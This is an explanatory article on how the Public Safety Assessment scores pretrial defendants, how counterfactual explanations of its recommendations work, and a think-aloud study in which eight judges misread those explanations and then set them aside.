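# How judges read counterfactual explanations of pretrial risk assessments

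## Pretrial release decisions and the Public Safety Assessment

A pretrial risk assessment is a scoring tool for judges deciding whether a person under arrest will wait for trial at home or in jail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a common tool in the United States, uses nine facts about a defendant's age, charge and record to produce two scores from 1 to 6 and a warning flag for violence. A local table, the release matrix, then converts the scores into a recommendation. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) showed eight sitting state judges such recommendations with counterfactual explanations, which state how the recommendation would differ if one fact about the defendant were different. The judges at first mistook the imagined facts for real ones, and after the researchers corrected them, they disregarded the explanations.

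### What the judge decides

A person booked into jail usually comes before a judge within 24 to 36 hours, according to *Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026), a study of the PSA in Multnomah County, Oregon. The charge is still unproven, and the judge must decide where the defendant will be until the case ends. The judge broadly has four options. The first is release on recognizance, which means the defendant goes free on a promise to return. The second is release with conditions, which range from a monthly phone call to electronic monitoring. The third is a money bond, a sum the defendant must put up to leave jail. The fourth is detention.

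Defendants given a money bond often stay in jail because they cannot pay it. *Pretrial release judgments* (2022), a study of first hearings in a large American city, cites research linking pretrial detention to the likelihood of conviction and the length of the sentence.

State law can remove some of these options. Illinois abolished money bail in 2023 under its Pretrial Fairness Act (PFA). *Bond Court Observations* explains that a judge there releases the defendant, with or without supervision, unless the prosecutor asks for detention and the judge finds it necessary. In California, the state supreme court ruled on April 30, 2026 that bail must be reasonably attainable and that in most cases judges cannot hold a defendant without bail. Davis Vanguard's *SF Public Defender Interns Launch Court Watch Study to Monitor Compliance* (2026) describes the ruling and doubts about whether judges will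 comply.

Pretrial hearings are short. In four Illinois counties, bond hearings lasted four to six minutes before the Pretrial Fairness Act (PFA). *Some Observations Pretrial Hearings Before and After the PFA* puts the median afterwards at four to seven minutes, though detention hearings grew longer. More than 50 volunteers spent a month watching detention hearings at a Chicago courthouse for the Illinois Network for Pretrial Justice's *Changing Landscapes* (2026). Judges were taking more time than under money bond, but the hearings had become less individualized than when the law was new.

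Judges can also have little information. Thurston County, in Washington State, lists what its judges consider besides the PSA: criminal history, the nature of the charge, the strength of the evidence, and what the prosecutor and defense counsel ask for. Much of this may reach the judge late. *Validation of the PSA in McLean County, IL* (Greiner, Stubenberg and Halen, 2020) reported that bond hearings in the Illinois county took place by video, and that in rare cases the prosecutor filed charges so close to the hearing that staff had no time to check whether the PSA scores were still valid.

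### From nine facts to two scores and a flag

The philanthropy Arnold Ventures backed the development of the PSA. Researchers built it from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions and tested it on another 500,000, according to the *PSA Research Summary* (2021) from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which promotes the tool and trains courts to use it. Staff take the nine facts from existing criminal justice databases, so nobody has to interview the defendant. This mattered in Multnomah County, where an earlier tool required a jail interview and staff could not assess everyone who came before a judge.

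The tool estimates the likelihood of three events. A failure to appear is a missed pretrial hearing to which the court responded with a warrant or similar order. A new criminal arrest is any arrest during pretrial release, including one by citation or summons. A new violent criminal arrest is an arrest in that period for a violent offense. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) sets out the points that each fact adds toward each event:

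| Factor | Failure to appear | New criminal arrest | New violent criminal arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at current arrest | – | 22 or younger: 2 | – |
| Current violent offense | – | – | 2, plus 1 if aged 20 or younger |
| Pending charge at the time of arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | 1 for any prior conviction | 1 | 1 for any prior conviction |
| Prior felony conviction | (same single point) | 1 | (same single point) |
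| Prior violent conviction | – | one or two: 1; three or more: 2 | one or two: 1; three or more: 2 |
| Failure to appear in the past 2 years | one: 2; two or more: 4 | one: 1; two or more: 2 | – |
| Failure to appear older than 2 years | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| Maximum | 7 | 13 | 7 |

The totals for failure to appear and new criminal arrest then go onto scales from 1 to 6, where a higher number means a higher risk:

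| Scaled score | Failure-to-appear points | New-arrest points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1–2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3–4 |
| 4 | 3–4 | 5–6 |
| 5 | 5–6 | 7–8 |
| 6 | 7 | 9–13 |

For violence, the assessment gives only a flag, which requires four or more points. Lovins and Magnuson explain that the developers merged point totals into bands on the other scales where they found no discernible difference in outcomes. One more point can therefore leave a defendant's score unchanged or move it into the next band.

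Yacoby and colleagues used an invented defendant, Jay McGrath, to teach the judges in their study how to read the report. McGrath is charged with public intoxication, a simple misdemeanor, and turned 23 a month before his arrest. He has no pending charge, felony conviction or violent conviction, but he has a prior misdemeanor conviction and a past sentence to incarceration. He has failed to appear at least twice in the past two years and at least once before that.

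He gets 6 points for failure to appear, with 1 for the prior conviction, 4 for the recent missed hearings and 1 for the older one. This converts to a scaled score of 5. He gets 5 points for new criminal arrest, with 1 for the misdemeanor conviction, 2 for the recent missed hearings and 2 for the sentence to incarceration. This is the lowest total that converts to a scaled score of 4. His prior conviction also gives him 1 of the 4 points needed for the violence flag.

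All of these points come from McGrath's record, and none come from the public intoxication charge. His recent missed hearings account for 4 of his 6 points on one scale and 2 of his 5 on the other.

### The release matrix and the judge's report

The scoring rules are the same everywhere. The release matrix is local. Each jurisdiction draws up its own grid, with one score along each side and a level of supervision in each cell, to fit its laws, its resources and its views about risk. Yacoby and colleagues call it by its older name, the Decision-Making Framework. Their version resembled New Jersey's, with letters in place of the usual abbreviations:

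| Letter | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| A | Release with no conditions |
| B | One phone contact a month and court reminders |
| C | One face-to-face contact a month, reminders, monitoring of court-ordered conditions, criminal history checks |
| D | As C, but face-to-face contact every two weeks |
| E | Electronic monitoring or home detention, weekly face-to-face contact, curfew, home visits |
| F | No release or, if released, money bond and maximum conditions |

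The report in the judges' tutorial shows a D for McGrath. Another county might treat him differently. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) includes the matrix used in that New Mexico county, where scores of 5 and 4 lead to the second-highest of four levels of pretrial monitoring. The charge can also override a matrix, as in New Jersey, where the instructions recommend no release on a murder charge whatever the scores.

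Option F conflicts with the guidance that now accompanies the tool. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* advises that a matrix should never include detention or financial conditions, because the matrix should help a judge choose conditions for someone the judge has already decided to release. Judges in Multnomah County follow this approach, using the scores to set the intensity of monitoring and not to choose between release and jail.

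The same guidance requires the report given to the judge to show the defendant's result on each of the nine factors, scaled scores for failure to appear and new criminal arrest, and whether the violence flag is present. Courts may not combine these into one number, and they must score with an automated system, not by hand. The required contents do not include how many points each factor added or how close the defendant was to a different score. A judge who wanted to know that about McGrath would have to go back to the tables.

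The judge makes the release decision. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* describes the scores as part of the information a judge weighs, and Greiner and colleagues state that the matrix's recommendation does not bind the court.

### Use and accuracy in 2026

The PSA is in routine use. By December 2025 it had reached 12 of New Mexico's 13 judicial districts, according to *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025). Multnomah County adopted it in June 2023 and completed 34,920 assessments in the following two and a half years. Missoula, a much smaller court system, completed about 300 in each quarter of 2025 (Montana Office of Court Administrator, *Missoula*, 2026). *Where Are PRAI Being Used*, an undated count, found that 11 entire states and another 178 counties used one of the common national instruments, which include the PSA.

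Researchers usually use a statistic called the area under the curve, or AUC, to measure how well the scores predict outcomes. For failure to appear, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen released defendant who missed court had a higher score than a randomly chosen one who did not. Guessing gives 0.5. In Multnomah County, Lovins and Magnuson found AUCs of 0.633 for failure to appear and 0.658 for new arrests, which are ordinary for criminal justice tools. Both were below 0.6 in felony cases. The violence flag's AUC was 0.524, barely better than guessing, and the county had already chosen to leave the flag out of the report that judges see.

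In Multnomah County, 43.6% of released people with McGrath's failure-to-appear score missed court, and 25.9% of those with his new-arrest score were jailed on a new arrest before their case closed. Severson and Ferguson looked at 1,335 people in Bernalillo County who faced felony charges and had both of his scores. Of these, 36.8% missed court and 27.1% had new criminal activity. So most people with McGrath's scores come to court, and most avoid new criminal activity. The scores sort people into groups but cannot show which members of a group will miss a hearing.

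Some of the nine factors do not predict well in every jurisdiction. In Bernalillo County, age at arrest had almost no correlation with new criminal activity, although being 22 or younger adds two points to the score. Greiner and colleagues also point out that researchers in all of these studies can observe only people whom a judge released. If judges respond to high scores by jailing the riskiest defendants, those defendants drop out of the data and the tool looks weaker than it is.

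### The dispute over pretrial risk tools

One argument for such tools is that judges are inconsistent. Lovins and Magnuson note that judges weigh the same facts differently, so people with similar charges and histories get different conditions in the same court system. A judge's career may contribute to these differences. Davis Vanguard's *Research Finds Judges’ Professional Backgrounds Linked to Higher Bail and Detention Decisions* (2026) reports that Oded Oren and Chad Topaz studied nearly 70,000 arraignments in New York City and found that judges with a background in law enforcement were more likely to order detention.

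A published table of points applies the same rule to everyone, and anyone can inspect it. McGrath's lawyer could recompute his scores and challenge any line of them, which no one can do with a judge's hunch. Supporters also claim better results. The *PSA Research Summary* says courts that adopt the tool can release more people without lowering court appearance rates or harming public safety.

Critics answer that a rule can be applied consistently and still be unfair. As Yacoby and colleagues summarize the argument, the tools depend on data that already reflect human bias and social inequality. If police arrest people more readily in one neighborhood than in another for the same conduct, residents of the first will have more convictions and so receive more points. Severson and Ferguson found no significant racial differences in how well the PSA predicted missed hearings and new criminal activity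 in Bernalillo County. That is evidence against one kind of bias, but it doesn't answer this objection, because the new arrests and charges used to check the PSA's predictions come from the same policing.

Missed hearings also depend on official practice. The rate in Bernalillo County rose from 19.7% before the Covid pandemic to 33.5% after it. Severson and Ferguson think the likely main cause was a 2022 court order that added mandatory status hearings, which gave defendants more chances to miss one.

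Evidence is mixed on how adopting a risk assessment tool affects racial disparities. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Pretrial Research Highlights in 2024* cites a review of 21 studies, covering adult and juvenile tools, that found little evidence that the tools led courts to treat racial groups differently. Yacoby and colleagues cite studies in which disparities grew because judges responded to recommendations more punitively when the defendant was Black. New Mexico's statewide validation could not even test the tool's accuracy by race because race and ethnicity were missing for 64.6% of its sample.

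Some critics would object even to an accurate tool, because they think a score lends scientific authority to jailing people who are awaiting trial and so helps sustain the policies behind mass incarceration. Bernalillo County's old matrix gives this concern some support. About 18% of the people in Severson and Ferguson's sample fell into cells marked for detention or maximum conditions, though all of them spent time free before their cases ended. In April 2023 the county removed the word "detain" from those cells but kept the same supervision levels.

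Validation studies cannot show whether using the PSA helps, because judges might use the scores badly or ignore them. Greiner and colleagues found moderate evidence that the PSA's scales were valid in McLean County, but warned that this gave no information on whether the county was better off for using them.

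## What a counterfactual explanation says

Jay McGrath's report recommends D, release with face-to-face contact every two weeks. One counterfactual explanation is that the recommendation would be B for a man whose profile was the same except that he had missed only one hearing in the past two years. The profile is the set of facts about a defendant that the tool takes as input. The PSA and the release matrix together are the model that turns the profile into a letter.

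### The nearest profile with a different result

The formal definition treats this as a search. Call McGrath's actual profile x and the model f, so that f(x) is the recommendation he received. Now pick another recommendation, y′. Many imagined profiles x′ would produce it, and the explanation uses the one closest to the real profile:

minimize d(x, x′) over all x′ for which f(x′) = y′

The letter d stands for a distance measure, a rule for calculating how different two profiles are. Yacoby and colleagues wanted their explanations to be sparse (changing few facts) and proximate (staying close to the original profile). A reader would struggle to follow an explanation that changed five of McGrath's nine facts, and an explanation about a man quite unlike him would reveal little about his D.

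The distance measure decides which profile counts as nearest. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, suggested this one as a sensible first choice:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

For each fact k, the formula takes the gap between the real and the imagined value and divides it by the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is how far people typically are from the median on that fact. It then adds up the results. Because of the division, a gap of a given size adds less to the total when people vary a lot on that fact. Adding plain gaps instead of squared ones favors counterfactuals that leave most facts unchanged.

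Wachter and colleagues showed how much the choice of distance measure matters with a small neural network that predicted first-year law school grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score. They looked for the smallest change that would give an average prediction to a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With unweighted squared distances, the answer was an exam score of 20.6 and a grade average of 8.4, which no student could have. Grades cover a much narrower range than exam scores, so this impossible change in grades counted as small. With the weighted measure, the grades stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9, which a real student could have. Both answers correctly describe the network.

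### Where the idea came from

*Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (Martens and Provost, 2014) gave an early version of the counterfactual explanation. It defined an explanation as a minimal set of words whose removal would change how a model classifies a document. Its main example was software that keeps advertisements off objectionable web pages. Staff had to tell customers why the software had blocked a page, but such models can use millions of different words, too many for anyone to understand a model by reading it. In one case, the model would have stopped classifying a page as adult content if six words had been missing. One of the six was "welcome", which seemed odd until Martens and Provost considered that adult sites often open with a welcome message and an age notice.

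Wachter and colleagues extended the idea to other kinds of input and to people affected by automated decisions. In their standard example, a bank tells an applicant with an income of £30,000 that it would have granted the loan if the income had been £45,000. They thought such a statement could help the applicant understand the decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. The company also doesn't have to explain the inner workings of a model that may have more than ten million parameters, or reveal trade secrets.

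Researchers were also interested in counterfactual explanations because psychologists and philosophers regard counterfactual thinking as central to human reasoning. Regulators wanted explanations of some kind, and Yacoby and colleagues mention recommendations from the UK Information Commissioner's Office and an expert group advising the European Union.

The PSA is an unusual place to apply the idea because its tables of points are short and public, so there is no black box. The reader is also a judge, who is neither the subject of the recommendation nor able to act on it as a loan applicant might. Yacoby and colleagues instead wanted to show judges the recommendation's sensitivity, meaning how much it changes when one input changes and the rest stay fixed. A judge could work this out from the tables, but not easily during a short hearing.

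### What the EU's highest court has endorsed

Wachter and colleagues argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contained no binding right to an explanation, but that companies should offer counterfactuals anyway. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the EU Court of Justice rejected the first claim and gave some support to the second.

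The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that people in her position have a genuine right to an explanation of how the system used their data to reach its result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

The judges were more cautious about counterfactuals. They wrote that the Vienna court handling the case "could, inter alia, find" it sufficient to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. The Court of Justice's press release is slightly more favorable, stating that such information "could in particular be appropriate". Neither text makes it compulsory. The judgment supports the general idea but does not specify a format, such as a nearest profile or a list of single changes.

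The ruling also does not apply to American pretrial hearings. It is EU law, and it concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, whereas a judge who reads a PSA report makes the release decision personally.

### McGrath's imagined changes

With only nine factors, Yacoby and colleagues could check every possible combination by computer instead of looking for a single nearest profile. They kept the combinations whose facts were consistent with one another, that differed from the real profile by a single edit, and that changed the recommendation. Distance here is the number of edits, so all the combinations they kept are equally near the real profile.

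McGrath's list has four changes. The judges saw each change and the resulting letter. The table adds the points and, in brackets, the scaled scores, which follow from the PSA's published rules:

| Imagined change | Failure-to-appear points (score) | New-arrest points (score) | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: the actual profile | 6 (5) | 5 (4) | D |
| One recent failure to appear instead of two or more | 4 (4) | 4 (3) | B |
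| No prior sentence to incarceration | 6 (5) | 3 (3) | C |
| Aged 21 or 22 instead of 23 or older | 6 (5) | 7 (5) | E |
| A pending charge at the time of the offense | 7 (6) | 8 (5) | F |

These edits are the same size in the tool's categories, but they change McGrath's history by different amounts. He had turned 23 a month before his arrest, so the age edit makes him only a few weeks younger. The incarceration edit removes an entire sentence of incarceration. The first edit could remove several missed hearings, because "two or more" might mean five.

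The list omits other edits because they would not change the result. Without the older failure to appear, McGrath would have 5 failure-to-appear points instead of 6, but his scaled score would still be 5. Even adding a prior felony conviction would leave him at D, because it would raise his new-arrest points from 5 to 6, and both totals convert to a scaled score of 4.

The consistency rule also prevents the method from deleting McGrath's only conviction, a misdemeanor, while keeping his sentence to incarceration, because he could not have received that sentence without a conviction. That edit would have given him 5 and 4 points, which convert to scores of 5 and 3 and a recommendation of C.

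### Why small edits cause large jumps

The jumps occur because point totals are grouped into score bands. In Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's tables, totals of 5 and 6 form one band on both scales. McGrath has 6 failure-to-appear points, so one more point would raise that score, but one fewer would leave it unchanged. He has 5 new-arrest points, so one fewer point would lower that score, but one more would leave it unchanged.

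This is why the edit to his recent missed hearings has such a large effect. It removes 2 points from one scale and 1 from the other, so both totals drop into a lower band and the recommendation moves past C to B. Deleting the sentence to incarceration removes 2 points from a single scale, so only one score falls and the recommendation changes to C. The matrix then adds more boundaries, because it groups many pairs of scores under six letters.

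The same fact can change the result for one defendant but not for another. One of the study's other examples is a defendant aged 21 or 22, charged with a marijuana felony, who also received a D. He has 4 failure-to-appear points, the top of the band below McGrath's. Adding one older failure to appear would take him to 5 points and from D to E, but it would not change McGrath's result.

### Claims that the explanation does not make

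A counterfactual explanation describes how a model's output would change if a fact about the defendant were different, but it is easy to mistake for a causal claim about the defendant. The calculation changes McGrath's jail history and holds every other fact fixed. If he had never gone to jail, other things in his life might have gone differently too, including whether he came to court. Wachter and colleagues left causal models out on purpose because they are hard to build and explain. They compare a predictive model to a person who finds someone trustworthy for being a Capricorn. That person's opinion would change if the birthday were different, but that would not be evidence that Capricorns can be trusted.

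For the same reason, the explanation does not forecast behavior. McGrath would get an E at 22 because the PSA adds 2 points for youth, and it adds them even in a place like Bernalillo County, where age predicted almost nothing. A judge would be wrong to take the E as evidence that McGrath would have been more dangerous a few weeks earlier, because it only reflects how the PSA scores age.

Loan applicants often read counterfactual explanations as advice, which is risky even when they can act on it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical 32-year-old who is told by a bank to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. She assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also work and that being two years older won't matter, but the explanation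 guarantees neither. Günther and colleagues also found that, for a simple model trained on German credit data, advice to build up savings held only as long as the applicant did not open a checking account.

The PSA is more predictable, since a longer record never lowers a score. Its explanations are still no use as advice about the current case, because McGrath cannot go back and attend the hearings he missed.

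McGrath's list shows only which single edits to his inputs would move him across a boundary. It does not rank the factors by importance. Some other methods do try to measure importance, such as SHAP, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. The study's tutorial blurred this distinction by telling judges that the list could help them understand the "importance" of each factor. A judge might reasonably conclude that the older failure to appear has no importance because it is not on the list. But if McGrath also had a pending charge, the older failure would make the difference between E and F. Wachter and colleagues similarly warn that an explanation that leaves a person's race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant to the decision.

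### Errors it can and cannot expose

How much these explanations help people challenge a decision depends on what went wrong. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) examines several kinds of error and reaches a fairly pessimistic conclusion. The paper assumes that a layperson is trying to overturn a fully automated decision, so its argument needs some adapting to a judge with a PSA report.

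Counterfactuals are most useful when a model relies on something it should not. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose rejection led to a lawsuit over the use of personality tests. If a better test result would have got him an interview, he has the start of a case, but he would still have to show that his illness lowered the result and that it was irrelevant to the job. The law school example is more direct, because for both students recorded as Black, the nearest change under the weighted measure included becoming white.

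The PSA would pass such a test because race is not one of its inputs, so changing McGrath's race could never change his letter. Passing would not answer the objection about unequal policing, because the explanation takes McGrath's record as given.

A model can also be sound in general and wrong about one person. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan whom a hospital's model labels as being at high risk of chronic fatigue. The explanation is that he would not be at high risk if he ate meat, presumably because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But he has thalassemia, which usually causes too much iron. He can see from the counterfactual which pattern the model applied, and he knows enough about medicine to recognize that it doesn't fit him. The same could happen in McGrath's case. Suppose he had exactly two recent missed hearings and was in the hospital for one of them. The list would show the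 judge that the recommendation depends on those hearings, but someone in the courtroom would have to explain why he was absent.

Counterfactuals are much less useful for catching mistakes in the data. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank refuses a mortgage because its record of the applicant's debts is wrong or out of date. She would discover the error only if the bank happened to tell her that a lower debt-to-income ratio would have got her the mortgage, and named a threshold she already met. Asking her to check the record would be simpler and more reliable.

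Many counterfactuals are true of any one decision, so an institution can also disclose only the ones that suit it. The study's method guards against this by listing every single edit that would change the result. If staff had wrongly recorded a sentence to incarceration for McGrath, his list would show that the entry was worth checking, but not that it was wrong.

Even a complete list of single edits leaves out combinations. Huang and Grote note that a hiring model might accept a candidate if he were a white man, although changing only his race or only his sex would make no difference. The same can happen with the PSA. Suppose staff had missed a violent felony conviction in McGrath's past. Adding it would take two edits, one for the felony and one for the violence. Each alone would leave him at D. Together they would bring him to 7 new-arrest points and an E, but his list would not show this.

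A mistake in the scoring software would be even harder to spot. If the program gave the wrong number of points for a pending charge, it would use the same wrong number to generate the explanation, so the explanation would match the score. Someone would have to recompute the score from the published table to find the error.

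## The think-aloud study of eight judges

A complete list of single edits is accurate information about the tool, but it is useful only to a judge who reads it as such. Yacoby and colleagues used a think-aloud study to investigate whether judges do. The eight judges said what they were thinking while deciding the cases of invented defendants.

### The judges and the cases

Four of the judges came from a state in the Mountain region and four from a state in the Southwest. They had 3 to 26.5 years of experience on the bench, with a mean of 16.4. All of them worked in districts that use the PSA with a release matrix, so only the explanation was new to them. The researchers approached some judges directly and found others by snowball recruitment, in which participants suggest other participants.

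The cases came from 500 anonymized records in an Iowa county that had used the PSA. The records supplied the charges, the nine facts and the recommendations. The researchers invented each defendant's race, date of birth and date of arrest, along with a name that readers would probably associate with that race. All the defendants were men charged with non-violent crimes.

The researchers chose the cases to cover a range of common charges and explanations, rather than picking them at random. Some explanations had edits toward a stricter recommendation, some toward a milder one, and some had both, as on Jay McGrath's list. This was a sensible way to find out how judges read different lists, but it means the study cannot show how often a judge would meet a confusing list in ordinary work.

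### What happened in a session

Each judge met the researchers on Zoom for about an hour. The session began with a short tutorial on the report and how to read the counterfactuals. The researchers then asked three comprehension questions, such as what the model would recommend if the defendant had one fewer prior conviction.

For each defendant, the judge saw the charge, the demographic details, the nine facts and the recommendation, talked through them aloud, and reached a release decision. The researchers showed the counterfactual explanation only after that, then asked whether the judge wanted to revise the decision and, if so, why. When a judge fell silent, they asked questions such as what had led the judge to an option.

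The screens showed the model's inputs in blue boxes and its outputs in red boxes. The blue boxes held the charge, the demographic details and the nine facts. The red boxes included the scores, the recommendation and the counterfactuals. An explanation with edits in both directions filled two red boxes. For McGrath, the left box would list the two edits that lead to B and C, and the right box would list the two that lead to E and F.

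The judges completed an average of 4.4 cases each, about 35 in total. They decided each of their cases twice, so the researchers could compare the two decisions without having to account for some judges being stricter than others. But some people change their answer simply because they are asked again, and the study had no comparison group of judges who decided a second time without seeing an explanation.

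### Why the training changed after four judges

Yacoby and colleagues gave the first four judges no advice on how they might use the counterfactuals because they did not want to influence the judges' behavior. Despite the tutorial and the comprehension questions, these judges misread the explanations. After the researchers corrected the misreading, the judges largely ignored the explanations.

The judges might have behaved this way because they didn't understand the instructions, which better instructions could help with, or they might have done so however well they understood. To find out, the researchers expanded the training for the remaining four judges.

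These judges got a live presentation that explained counterfactual explanations and gave examples of their use. One example was a defendant aged 22 or 23, around the age when the PSA stops adding points for youth. A judge could look at the recommendation on the other side of that cutoff and adjust for it, depending on how much the judge thought age mattered. McGrath is such a defendant. He got a D but would have got an E a few weeks earlier. A judge who thought those weeks made no difference might treat his case as somewhere between a D and an E.

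The researchers also asked these judges to explain the counterfactuals back to them, and nearly all explained them well. The researchers had hoped that a live presentation would hold the judges' attention better than a written tutorial, which people can skim, and would make it easier to ask questions. The judges did seem more comfortable asking questions in this format.

The training did not prevent the misreading. Judges behaved so similarly in the two rounds that Yacoby and colleagues report the results together. In their discussion they say that all eight judges misread the explanations at first, but in their results section they say, slightly more cautiously, that judges "almost always" took the changes as real. Both statements can be true if every judge made the mistake, but not with every explanation.

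Describing a format is easier than applying it in the middle of a decision, which may be why judges could explain the idea correctly and then misread an example of it. The comprehension question about the prior conviction was also a poor test for this mistake, because a judge only had to find the right line and read off the letter. A judge who believed that the conviction had really disappeared from the record would have given the same answer. A question about how many convictions the defendant actually had would have distinguished judges who made this mistake from those who didn't.

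The comparison between rounds has other weaknesses. The state changed along with the training, so either could have explained an improvement in the second group. With four judges in each round, the study also could not detect a modest benefit, such as judges catching the mistake a case or two sooner. The researchers acknowledged that the new training might prime judges to use the explanations in particular ways, which would make it more surprising that these judges ignored them.

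### How the judges read the explanations

The judges at first mistakenly read the explanations as factual, taking the stated change as a revision to the defendant's actual profile. When an edit gave a defendant one failure to appear instead of two, a judge whom Yacoby and colleagues call P8 took this as the current record, saying "he's only got one failure to appear". P4 later recalled thinking "I was supposed to assume that one of these risk factors had changed". Judges who read the explanations this way reconsidered their decisions, as they would if the defendant's record had been corrected.

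This reading caused trouble when a screen showed edits in both directions. Four judges tried to work out which version of the defendant was real. P1 complained that "you're offering me two choices and one set of answers" and could not continue. P2 asked of the defendant, "Is he the less one or is he the more one?" P3 wondered whether two of the listed options had both changed, and P8 asked which red box the question was about.

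McGrath's list shows why they could not find an answer. It gives B if he had missed only one recent hearing and F if he had a pending charge, but has no entry for both changes together. Under the PSA's published rules, both changes would give him 5 failure-to-appear points and 7 new-arrest points, which convert to scores of 5 and 5 and a recommendation of E. A judge who believed that both changes had happened could not get that E by choosing between B and F or by taking the midpoint.

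The mistake was easier to miss when every edit moved the recommendation in the same direction. P6 saw five edits that all led to stricter recommendations and remarked that a pending charge "could certainly change" the decision. Nothing on that screen obviously contradicted a reading of the edits as facts.

Hypothetical pending charges bothered the judges most. P8 said, "I would want to know what the actual pending charge was". The defendant had no pending charge, and the PSA adds the same points for any pending charge, from shoplifting to robbery. But the question is reasonable from a judge who believes the defendant has another open case, because its seriousness would matter to the release decision.

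P5's response was less clear-cut. The tool recommended A for the defendant, but would have recommended B with another failure to appear and C with a pending charge. P5 said that the pending charge was the bigger factor. Yacoby and colleagues count this as a factual reading, since P5 seemed to weigh the imagined facts as reasons for a decision. A judge who correctly described the tool could have said much the same, because the tool also treats the pending charge as more serious in this case.

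Whenever a judge seemed to misread an explanation, the researchers stressed that the changes were hypothetical and illustrated how the tool worked. The judges then stopped considering the changes. P3 said, "I would still choose the same. No change." P7 went back to the charge and the defendant's lack of missed hearings, and kept the original decision. P6 asked the question that became the paper's title: "If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?" P8 also kept the original decision, but felt "more firmly convinced I was right".

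P4 was the only judge who said when an explanation might matter, for example if one small edit moved the recommendation by several letters.

### Did the explanations change any decisions?

Yacoby and colleagues state in their abstract that the explanations did not alter the judges' decisions, but they report in their results that judges updated their decisions while they thought the changes were real. The two statements describe different moments. A judge could give up to three answers about one defendant: a first decision, a revised decision based on the misreading, and a final decision after the correction. The abstract's claim makes sense if it compares the first decision with the final one.

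P4's comments support this interpretation. When P4 realized the mistake, they could not remember their answers to earlier cases, but said that the answers before and after each explanation "should be identical". So P4 had already worked through other cases with the wrong reading and no longer stood by any revisions made there.

The study shows that the misreading affected some decisions, but the paper does not report how many of the roughly 35 decisions changed, whether the changes favored release or restriction, or how large they were. The phrase "almost always" describes how often judges misread an explanation, and a judge could misread one without changing the decision.

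The claim that the explanations had no effect also depends on the researchers' presence. Because the judges were speaking aloud, the researchers noticed each misunderstanding and corrected it. If the judges had taken the survey alone, their revised decisions would have been recorded as their answers, and an analyst who saw only those might have concluded that the explanations were influencing judges as intended.

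### What think-aloud evidence can show

Researchers usually raise two doubts about think-aloud studies, which *Comparing Eye-Tracking and Verbal Reports in L2 Reading Process Research* calls reactivity and veridicality. Reactivity means that having to speak changes how people think. Veridicality is whether their reports are complete and accurate.

*Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* describes a meta-analysis of 94 studies. Participants who only voiced their current thoughts performed about as well as people who worked in silence. Those who also had to explain their thinking generally performed better. The researchers asked the judges for both their thoughts and their reasons. If explaining had its usual effect, it should have helped the judges notice their mistake, so judges reading the same screen silently might have done worse.

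*What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, a study of how physicians reach a diagnosis, notes that people can report only the thoughts they are paying attention to. They may also give more respectable answers when a researcher is listening. *Tell Us What You Really Think* adds that asking people to voice or recall their thoughts is safer for accuracy than asking them to explain or justify those thoughts.

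These points make the evidence for the misreading stronger than the evidence for why judges ignored the explanations afterwards. The judges revealed the misreading in passing remarks and in questions to the researchers, before anyone had suggested they might be mistaken. It was also unflattering to reveal, and P1 apologized for "being dense".

The judges gave their reasons for ignoring the explanations after a correction, and often in reply to a direct question. Judges have a professional interest in saying that only real facts count. Each judge had also announced a decision a few minutes earlier, and most people prefer to look consistent. The reasons may well be sincere, but this design cannot show that they caused the judges' behavior.

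An explanation could also have effects that neither the decision nor the judge's comments reveal. It might make a judge more confident without changing the outcome, as P8's remark about being more convinced suggests. A judge who learns that the recommendation depended on missed hearings might also question the defendant more closely about them. The study could not observe this because the judges had no defendant to question.

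### How far the results extend

All eight judges misread the explanations, which is compatible with a true rate among all judges of anywhere from about 63% to 100%. If 63% of all judges would misread them, the chance that eight picked at random would all do so is 0.63 to the eighth power, or about 2.5%. That is the conventional cut-off for the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. For the four judges who had the live training, the same calculation gives a lower end of about 40%.

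The finding that corrected judges did not change their decisions is uncertain because the study was small. If none of eight randomly chosen judges changed a decision, as many as 37% of all judges could still sometimes do so. Small effects on individual cases would be even harder to detect. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, cites a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. If explanations changed 7% of decisions and every case were independent, about one in twelve sets of 35 cases would contain no changes. At 3.5%, more than one in four sets would contain none. An explanation that judges see after the recommendation might easily have an effect this small.

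These calculations assume random sampling, but the study used snowball recruitment, which tends to find people who know one another. Judges in the same circle may share training and opinions about the PSA. Judges who volunteer for an hour with researchers may also be more curious about algorithms than their colleagues. The direction of any resulting bias is unclear, because curious judges might read more carefully, or they might be more willing to accept whatever change they thought the researchers had made.

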